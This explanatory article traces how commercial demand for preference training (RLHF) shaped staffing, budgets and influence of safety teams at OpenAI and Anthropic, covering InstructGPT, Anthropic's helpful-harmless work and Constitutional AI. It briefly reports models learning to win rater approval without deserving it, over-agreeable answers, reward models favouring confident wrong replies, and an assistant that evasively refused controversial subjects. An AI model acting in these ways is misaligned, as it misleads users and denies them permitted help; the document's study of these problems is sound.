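# How commercial demand for preference training changed staffing and budgets in AI lab safety teams

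## Preference training, safety teams and how influence can be measured

Preference training trains a language model on human judgements of which of its answers is better. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017 as part of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. By 2023 the method was standard in commercial chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls it a key component in the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Product teams now needed a technique that had come from safety research, and the labs had to decide who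 would do the work, who would pay for it and whom those people would report to.

### How preference training works

A language model trained only on bulk text, the first and largest stage of training, continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with a Llama model given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model with further training, names the president, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Labs call all training after the bulk-text stage post-training. Preference training, in its classic form, has four steps.

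Preference training begins with people writing good answers to sample prompts. The model trains on these demonstrations by next-word prediction, as in pretraining, until it reliably answers questions instead of continuing them.

The next step is comparison, in which the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt and a person picks the best. In one of Lambert's examples, the user is panicking about a presentation the next day. Answer A calls this a normal reaction to stress, suggests a single practice run and tells the user to choose one or two points that the audience should remember. Answer B tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Both give sound advice, and it would be hard to write a rule that separates them, but a rater can choose between them in seconds.

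The third step turns many such choices into a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. If *r*(*x*, *A*) is the reward for answer *A* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

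When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the reward model gives the warm answer 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the warm answer is about 73%. A difference of 2 would make it about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. During training, the reward model's penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the blunt one. Over thousands of comparisons,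 these penalties push the rewards towards the raters' taste. Because raters make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers usually lower the score when the language model's answers drift far from those it would have given before this step. The score only approximates what people want, and a model trained long enough on that score will produce answers that score well without being good.

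Labs usually repeat these steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, developers of production systems keep revising the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models. This continuing work needs a permanent team, a steady supply of raters and a share of the lab's processors, whereas a one-off research project needs a few researchers for a few months. Lambert puts the technical teams that train language models at tens to hundreds of people, with data and compute costs in the millions of dollars. He also notes that RLHF is now only one part of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, covers some newer variants, in which AI systems replace human raters or the reward comes from answers that a program can check. By Lambert's account, RLHF attracted much of the interest in post-training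 in early 2023, which is why labs' decisions about who owned it mattered so much in those years.

### One method, two purposes

Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to give machines goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify", such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a simple scoring rule for either task, but the robot may then satisfy the rule without doing what the programmer wanted. The researchers linked this difficulty to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. If a system learns the goal from human choices, nobody has to write it down. A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the approach into a research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reasoning that users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want.

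Customers who buy access to a language model want it to follow instructions, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's alignment team applied preference training to customers' prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured success mainly by how often raters preferred the trained model's replies.

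The overlap was partly deliberate. Leike and colleagues wanted alignment methods to be economical, meaning that an aligned system should cost no more and perform no worse than an unaligned one. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to build unaligned systems. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance the alignment tax. By this standard, a safety method that customers will pay for is a success, and commercial demand for it does not show that its inventors abandoned their safety goals.

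The commercial and safety purposes of preference training diverge when tasks become too hard for people to judge. Casper and colleagues argue that RLHF is fundamentally limited because people evaluate difficult work poorly and can be misled, so a model may learn to win approval without deserving it. A product team can tolerate this as long as customers are satisfied, but for alignment researchers it is the central problem. It leads them to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided.

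### The teams involved

The term "safety team" covers groups with quite different jobs. OpenAI's job advertisements, most of them undated, show how one lab divides the work. Alignment researchers look for methods that make models follow human intent. *Research Engineer, Human-Centered AI* advertises a role with this aim, including in adversarial and high-stakes settings, and describes high-quality human and synthetic data as a critical input. Post-training staff prepare particular models for release. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* describes a team that trains models for ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API. The company wants candidates with a passion for "product-driven research" and expects them to improve capability and performance, though the team must also ensure that the models are safe.

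Product safety means keeping released models within bounds. At OpenAI, this work belongs to Safety Systems, an organisation that builds evaluations and safeguards for models in real-world use. Preparedness teams deal with catastrophic risks. OpenAI's job listing *Data Scientist, Preparedness* places its team inside Safety Systems. Another listing, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, says the team's tasks include predicting the dangerous capabilities of frontier models and keeping safeguards on schedule to meet extreme threats.

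Human data teams produce the demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and expert-written tasks used in training. Safety and product work can be closely linked on these teams. In OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research*, engineers turn experimental alignment research into production systems, including ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Human Data*, one team both improves the flagship products and contributes to the work of Preparedness and Safety Systems. Spending on that team could therefore count as a safety cost or a product cost, depending on which part of its work one considers.

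Team names are a poor guide to which work is safety work. OpenAI uses the label "human alignment" for a research post in consumer devices that focuses on personalization and lists RLHF and recommender systems as relevant experience, although the researcher would work closely with safety staff. Another OpenAI post, on the personality of its AI agents, involves studying which behaviours produce trust, satisfaction and continued use, and improving reward models. It uses the technique that Christiano and colleagues described, partly to build customer loyalty.

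### Two readings of the same history

On the influence reading, commercial demand for preference training gives a lab's safety researchers more influence. The product depends on a technique that few people understand, and many of those people work on safety, so managers hire more of them, give them budgets for compute and data, and involve them in training the models the company will sell. The researchers can then shape how those models behave, and managers take their objections to a release seriously because the company cannot easily do without them.

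On the absorption reading, the same demand leads safety researchers to do capability work, which mainly makes models more useful or more powerful. Launch dates start to determine what they work on. They spend their time on tone, formatting and instruction-following for the next model, and postpone problems that no customer is asking them to solve. Some move permanently to post-training. The improved chatbots bring in revenue, which the lab spends on larger models.

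Classifying individual projects as safety or capability work does not show which reading is correct. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, hold that no clear boundary separates the two, and they list usefulness to the product, reputation and regulation among companies' incentives to do safety research. Both readings can also be true at once. A researcher who moves from an alignment group to post-training may gain control over a model with millions of users but lose the chance to work on anything else. A single lab may have ample resources for product safety and too few for long-range alignment research. Some changes may support neither reading. The leading labs expanded quickly after 2020, so a safety team could double in size and still make up a smaller share of the company's staff.

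### Five markers of influence

Five things are concrete enough to compare from one lab to another.

| Marker | What it covers | Evidence of influence | Evidence of absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | People whose main job is safety, in number and as a share of research staff | Safety teams keep pace with the lab and retain their people | Post-training grows while safety teams lag, or grows by taking their staff |
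| Compute and money | Processors, salaries and human data that a safety team can direct | The team receives what managers promised and spends it on its own research | Spending on human data rises, but product teams decide its use |
| Reporting line | The executive to whom the team's head answers | The head answers to the chief executive or the board, or to someone with no launch to deliver | The head answers to whoever is responsible for shipping the next model |
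| Say over releases | Power to delay, change or stop a launch | The team's objection visibly alters a release | Managers consult the team late or overrule it |
| Freedom to choose research questions | Who sets the agenda, and how far ahead it looks | The team pursues problems with no near-term product use | The agenda shrinks to the behaviour of the next model |

Some of these markers are better evidence of influence than others. Authority over releases comes closest to what most people mean by influence, but outsiders rarely see it because a successful objection may leave no public trace. Headcount is easier to find but is weaker evidence, since a researcher can keep a safety title while doing product work. Compute is informative when a lab has made a public commitment that others can check, as OpenAI did when it promised 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team. Reporting lines are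 easy to establish but hard to interpret. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. This could have meant that safety staff would be involved earlier in research decisions, or that nobody senior would speak for safety alone any longer, and only the other markers can show which.

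Publications give a partial view of research freedom. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on improving human feedback made up the largest share, at 39%, and interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, made up 24%. They found no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developers. Commercial influence on the agenda could explain this pattern, but the 39% could also reflect researchers' own priorities. Alignment researchers had chosen to prioritize human feedback before it had any commercial value, and the category includes scalable oversight methods that were then too immature to help a product.

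### Limits of the evidence

The labs do not publish safety budgets, and outsiders could not easily estimate them because the same raters and reward models serve both safety and commercial purposes. The closest public figures are advertised salaries. OpenAI listed the post-training job at $295,000 to $555,000 a year plus equity, but did not say how many such people it employs. Counts of safety staff come mostly from current or former employees and from journalists, who may define "safety" differently. Delaney and colleagues warn that published papers are an incomplete record too, since a company may withhold safety research that would help its competitors.

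Sometimes even a team's existence is disputed. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed that report, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added the company's reply that the team remains. If a lab spreads a team's duties across other groups, both accounts can be partly true, and a headcount will depend on which one the person counting accepts.

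Departures are the most tempting evidence and need the most careful interpretation. People leave because they disagree with a company's direction, a rival offers more, they want to found something of their own, or some combination of these, and those who explain themselves in public may not be typical of those who go. A footnote in the InstructGPT paper gives the new affiliations of two authors who had left OpenAI by the time it appeared, Amanda Askell (Anthropic) and Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center), but not their reasons for leaving.

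## OpenAI's alignment team and InstructGPT, 2017 to 2022

Paul Christiano is the only person who worked on all four papers, published between 2017 and 2022, that took preference training from simulated robots to a commercial language model. In each paper, the researchers gave a safety reason for the work. They also made the method cheaper or more reliable, which made it useful to OpenAI's business.

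### Robots, stories and summaries

When Christiano and colleagues wrote the 2017 paper, he, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience, more than any lab can pay people to score. The researchers used a reward model to score behaviour in place of a person, so they needed human judgements on less than 1% of what the system did. With 900 of their own judgements, made in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. For an Atari game, they estimated that the processors cost about $25 and 5,000 human judgements about $36, assuming the US minimum wage.

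One of their results suggested that human feedback would be a continuing expense. When the researchers collected all the judgements at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

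Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language. All eight researchers were at OpenAI. They reasoned that people often express complicated values in words, so learning rewards from language was a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe" outside the laboratory. They started with a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, and bought judgements from Scale AI, a company that recruits and manages raters. Five thousand judgements were enough to teach the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

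Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 judgements the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text, possibly because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Scale's raters also often disagreed with the researchers. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, a rater and a researcher agreed 46% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this problem largely by managing the raters better. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. Raters choosing between two summaries then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. In a footnote, they credit the project to OpenAI's "Reflection team", led by Christiano.

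The team's longer-term reason for studying summaries was that more powerful systems would probably make subtler mistakes with worse consequences. A summariser that invents facts does little damage, and people can easily catch it. The results also had an obvious commercial use. In 61% of comparisons, a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model ten times its size, trained only on examples, did so in 43%. The preference-trained models owed part of their advantage to writing longer summaries, but the largest one still beat the human summaries after the team corrected for length.

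### Customers' prompts as training data

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model. In early 2021 it added a test version of the first InstructGPT model, which the alignment team had trained only on demonstrations. Few customers sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so contractors had to invent most of the early prompts, basing some on the uses companies had described when applying for access.

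Once the test version was available, customers supplied the prompts. They tried the model in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with the API, where OpenAI notified them that it could train future models on their text. Ouyang and colleagues left out prompts from customers' live products because it was easier to get informed consent in the Playground. In the last stage of training, every prompt came from a customer.

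| Dataset | Purpose | Training prompts | Share from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Show the model good answers | 12,725 | 11% |
| Rankings | Train the reward model | 33,207 | 80% |
| Practice prompts | Reinforcement learning, with no new human judgements | 31,144 | 100% |

For each prompt in the ranking set, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking provided six to 36 pairwise comparisons for training the reward model, rather than the single comparison that a choice between two answers would have provided, so the set contained many more comparisons than prompts. The demonstration set was less varied than its size implies, because the researchers often built several training examples from one instruction.

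The arrangement let the alignment researchers test their methods on real requests, and it made the model better at the work customers were already sending. But Ouyang and colleagues saw a problem in aligning the model partly to the wishes of OpenAI's customers, whose interests might differ from those of the people using the customers' products. A customer might, for example, want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

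About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, produced the demonstrations and rankings. The researchers chose them partly for their ability to recognise sensitive or offensive text, and kept the group small to stay in close contact with them. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money the team usually paid for only one judgement on each.

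Commercial and safety aims conflicted in the instructions to contractors. While producing training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Training a model to refuse requests would have meant deciding which requests were harmful in which settings, and the researchers left those decisions to later work. In most cases, therefore, InstructGPT followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

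Commercial pressure may explain this choice, since a product manager would probably have chosen the same order of priorities, but the researchers also had their own reasons. They counted helpfulness as part of alignment, and it is hard to study which instructions a model should refuse if it cannot follow instructions.

### What the training changed

Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 an introduction with examples of instructions and good answers. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best introduction, and the team used the more successful one.

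This test could have favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from people who were already using InstructGPT models and some of the judges had also produced the training data. But the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The team also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks that included no comparisons from OpenAI's contractors. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. A developer could therefore use public data to get part of the way to an instruction-following model, but the specially collected human data gave much better results on OpenAI's customer prompts.

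InstructGPT's safety improved less evenly than its appeal to customers. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it invented material in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction, and it showed no improvement on tests of bias. The small model that contractors preferred to the full GPT-3 was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Even the largest InstructGPT could be too agreeable, and it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

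### Measuring and reducing the alignment tax

Preference training also lowered the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense through sentence completion, and on French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and looked for ways to reduce it.

Their remedy was to keep some of the model's original training going during reinforcement learning. The model then had to maximise

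$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

*r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. π is the probability the model now gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. The β term penalizes drift from the starting model. With β at 0.02, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.05 points of reward. The last term rewards the model for predicting *z*, a passage from GPT-3's original training text. Its coefficient, γ, is zero without the remedy, and the team set it to 27.8. They added eight examples of the original text for every practice answer.

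This made the declines in scores smaller on every affected benchmark, and on HellaSwag the model scored higher than GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, a later version of SQuAD, and translation. Raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without this change. The team also tried increasing β to hold the model closer to its starting point, but this reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Adding the original text could also bring back undesirable behaviour found in that text.

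The remaining losses on public benchmarks mattered little to OpenAI's business. Such benchmarks mostly test tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Raters preferred the aligned model by a wide margin on customers' prompts, so the training was a net benefit to the company.

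### Why the cost suited a business

Labs measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days. One is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations every second for a day. GPT-3's initial training took 3,640. According to Ouyang and colleagues, training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, or 0.13% of that amount, and the final InstructGPT run took 60, or 1.6%. Together they come to

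$$\frac{4.9+60}{3{,}640}\approx 1.8\%$$

This percentage covers two final training runs and leaves out the reward model, failed experiments, contractors' pay and the researchers' salaries. The researchers said that data collection and all the training runs, including experimental ones, still cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but they did not say what fraction.

OpenAI had already paid for GPT-3, so it had to decide only how to use the next 65 petaflop/s-days of computation. Extending the original training by 2% would have produced a model that customers could hardly have told apart from the old one. Preference training with the same amount of computation produced a model that raters preferred to the old one 85% of the time. A company could also save money by serving the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose answers people still preferred to GPT-3's. The computation needed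 for each word grows roughly with the number of parameters, so the smaller model would cost a small fraction as much to serve.

Ouyang and colleagues also argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They presented this as a lesson for alignment research, and it was also a good argument for funding their team. In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default language models in its API.

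The researchers valued commercial use because it showed them where their techniques worked and where they failed. Earlier alignment research had mostly involved theory, small artificial problems or public datasets. The researchers acknowledged that work on current models does not directly address problems that would arise only with systems more intelligent than people. In a footnote, they distinguished their project from ordinary commercial fine-tuning by its purpose, although customers received the same model either way. Commercial fine-tuning aims at good performance on one company's tasks, whereas they wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems.

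### The people behind the papers

Footnotes to the papers show that some researchers stayed and others left. The 2020 paper lists seven people as members of the Reflection team, and four of them, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Christiano, were among InstructGPT's nine primary authors. By then the group was called the "Alignment team" and was led by Lowe and Leike. Leike, one of the DeepMind researchers on the 2017 paper, had moved to OpenAI by 2021 and later co-led Superalignment. Amodei worked on the three earlier papers but not on InstructGPT, because he had left with the group that founded Anthropic.

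The footnotes do not show whether OpenAI renamed the Reflection team or built a new one around some of its members. They credit InstructGPT to a single alignment team but do not show whether that team had separate groups for applied and longer-term work. The author list does not show where most of the primary authors went after the project.

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. In a December 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, however, Filan introduced him as a researcher who had eventually run the language model alignment team, which suggests a narrower role that began later.

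Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning future AI systems. The move could reflect frustration with commercial work as OpenAI's product business grew, or it could have been a natural step for someone trained in theory. He has since defended his part in developing preference training against critics who think it mainly accelerated AI.

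He returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. Because he advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, he agreed to stay out of all its model evaluations and any of its work involving OpenAI.

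Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned of a meaningful risk that people could lose control of AI very soon. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company rose to the occasion, and he wanted outsiders to judge all developers by behaviour and results they could verify. The position gives a founder of preference training a formal role in overseeing OpenAI's safety work. It is weak evidence of how much power the alignment team had when he left, because he was appointed five years later, and to a board instead of a research group.

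### The five markers by 2022

The strongest evidence of commercial influence concerns compute and money. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could train an Atari player in about a day on one rented graphics processor. The language models in the later papers grew from 774 million parameters in 2019 to 6.7 billion in 2020 and 175 billion in InstructGPT. By then, the alignment team could work on OpenAI's largest language model and had about 40 contractors, far more than a small research project would normally receive. The papers do not show whether the team's leaders controlled this budget or had to ask product managers for it.

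Headcount is less clear. The summarisation paper had nine authors and InstructGPT had 20, but only nine of the 20 were primary authors. By comparison, the Reflection team had seven members in 2020. An author list may include people from other teams and omit alignment researchers working on something else. It also doesn't show whether alignment staff grew faster or slower than the rest of OpenAI. The reporting line is even harder to establish, because the footnotes name the team's leaders but not the executives above them.

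The team clearly influenced how OpenAI's released models behaved, since the company replaced its default models with ones the team had trained. But the InstructGPT paper contains no example of the team delaying or stopping a launch, and customers were using the first model while the researchers were still working on its safety problems. A company can readily accept advice that makes its product more attractive, so the episode does not show how managers would have responded to an objection that cost them sales.

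The team continued longer-term research alongside product work. In 2021, five of InstructGPT's nine primary authors, including Leike and Christiano, published a method for summarising whole books with human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues connected that project to aligning superhuman systems, because people find it difficult to judge a summary of an entire book directly.

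## Anthropic, where safety research and product training share a company

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI on making language models larger, and some of them had also trained models on human judgements. In 2021 they set up a company in which safety research and commercial models would depend on each other, so safety researchers never had a separate product organisation to win over.

### The departures from OpenAI

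Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and others followed over the next few months. Seven co-founders still share control of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (International Business Times, 2026): chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

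Amodei and Brown had worked on the 2017 preference-training paper and on the method's first application to language. But the group's best-known work at OpenAI was on capability. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several members of the company's founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, which predict how much a model improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. Others in the group had studied the inner workings of vision models.

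Amodei has described scaling and human feedback as parts of one programme. He says he and his colleagues enlarged OpenAI's language models partly because the early ones were too weak for preference training to achieve much. The published papers fit this account, since the team applied preference training to a larger model each time. They do not show how much the safety motive mattered, and GPT-3 would have interested OpenAI's managers even without that motive.

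In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei attributed the departures to a disagreement over how a company should build powerful AI. He rejected the common explanation that people left because of Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and licensed GPT-3 the following year. He said people at OpenAI had argued about the terms of the Microsoft deal, but he had no objection to selling models and had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He has also stressed in interviews that people need to be able to trust their leaders' motives.

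Amodei did not describe a quarrel over research methods. The people who left kept working on preference training and large language models, and had published a paper on both by the end of 2021. But Amodei's account gives only one side of the dispute, and he has had a rival company to promote ever since.

### Why the founders wanted frontier models

*Core views* explains why people worried about advanced AI would build it. Anthropic expected to learn more about safety from experiments than from theory, and thought those experiments required the most capable models. Some dangers might appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce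 convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It thought avoiding the research would be worse, because the most cautious researchers would then study systems far behind the frontier.

The essay doesn't discuss money. Frontier models cost more than research grants usually cover, so a lab that needs them has to find investors, and investors expect customers. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, objected to this omission in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay. He pointed out that the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all have strong incentives to accelerate. He thought that if Anthropic meant to resist these incentives, it needed to explain how.

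Anthropic argued that RLHF was safety research even though it also makes money. It said that Constitutional AI and its other later methods would have been impossible without RLHF, and that models that are more honest and easier to correct can help with alignment research. It also hoped that other developers would invest more in safety once they saw that alignment work made models more valuable.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, which is some evidence that safety concerns could outweigh commercial ones. The company began deploying Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, so Anthropic may have lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. However, the only account of the decision comes from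 Anthropic, which was a young company with few customers and may also have had practical reasons to wait.

### Collecting judgements of help and harm

Anthropic's first assistant needed almost no human data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Two of the researchers wrote most of the data, as 14 imaginary conversations with a well-behaved assistant totaling about 4,600 words. Placing these before a user's request made a large model behave more like that assistant, with little or no loss of ability on other tasks.

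Askell and colleagues described human feedback as complex and potentially costly, and looked for ways to use less of it. They first trained reward models on public data, including Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits that other users had quickly reverted as vandalism. The reward models then learned more from a given number of human comparisons.

The comparisons came a few months later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any task they could put in writing and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply.

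| Stage | Model that answered | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model trained to act as if it had read sample conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Filtered | The same model, with a reward model choosing among several answers, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Preference-trained models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |
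| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

After the first stage, nearly all the new data concerned helpfulness. Anthropic had no public product at the time, but at a company selling a chatbot, the same pattern would suggest that product training was absorbing safety research.

The researchers managed their workers much less closely than OpenAI's Reflection team had. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from Upwork. Early in the project, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. The researchers let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project.

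Anthropic asked workers to pick the worse reply, a choice that put research ahead of the assistant's quality. This let workers lead a model deep into bad behaviour, which suited Anthropic's separate studies of harmful output. But the resulting data contained many examples of conversations going wrong and few of a model handling a harmful request well. The researchers thought this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to collect the data differently.

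### The alignment tax on larger models

Preference training made Anthropic's small models worse at a wide range of standard tests. Its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before when given worked examples, and without examples they improved on every test except TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. Models already specialized in Python also wrote better code after training on ordinary conversations. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses".

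OpenAI's team had found that its 175-billion-parameter model scored worse on several tests after the training, and had to add original training text to shrink the losses. Anthropic's researchers did not do this. The results are hard to compare directly because the labs used different models, different human data and mostly different tests. Together they suggest that the tax depends on how a lab does the training and can be small for a large model.

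This removed the main commercial objection to funding alignment work. The researchers concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training, since the trained models were easier to use and no less capable. They also found that workers preferred their best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but warned against expecting the same result in real use.

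The same paper gives a good example of the problem that customers might not notice. In one test, a person asks how US presidential elections work. One reply is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other is a confident explanation with mistakes, including the claim that there are 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward models strongly preferred the confident reply. Workers also often chose replies with broken web addresses.

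### Replacing human labels with written principles

The assistant this project produced was often evasive. It refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving empty answers for the rest of the conversation. Workers had rewarded evasive answers because they were harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by replacing human judgements of harm with those of a language model that followed a short list of written principles.

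Their method starts with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless. In the paper's example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they tell it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. The researchers repeated this four times for each prompt, using a randomly chosen principle from a set of 16 each time, and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

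In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model acts as the judge. The judge sees a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, and has to pick A or B. If *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the probabilities it gives to those two choices, the target for the reward model is

$$t_A=\frac{P(\mathrm{A})}{P(\mathrm{A})+P(\mathrm{B})}$$

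If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, with the remainder going to other words, the reward model is trained to predict that A wins 75% of the time. A human choice would have recorded only that A won. Bai and colleagues found that these graded targets worked much better than simple wins and losses, probably because the judge's confidence was a fairly accurate guide to how often it was right. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

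| Material | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | None |
| Harmlessness comparisons | None | 182,831 |

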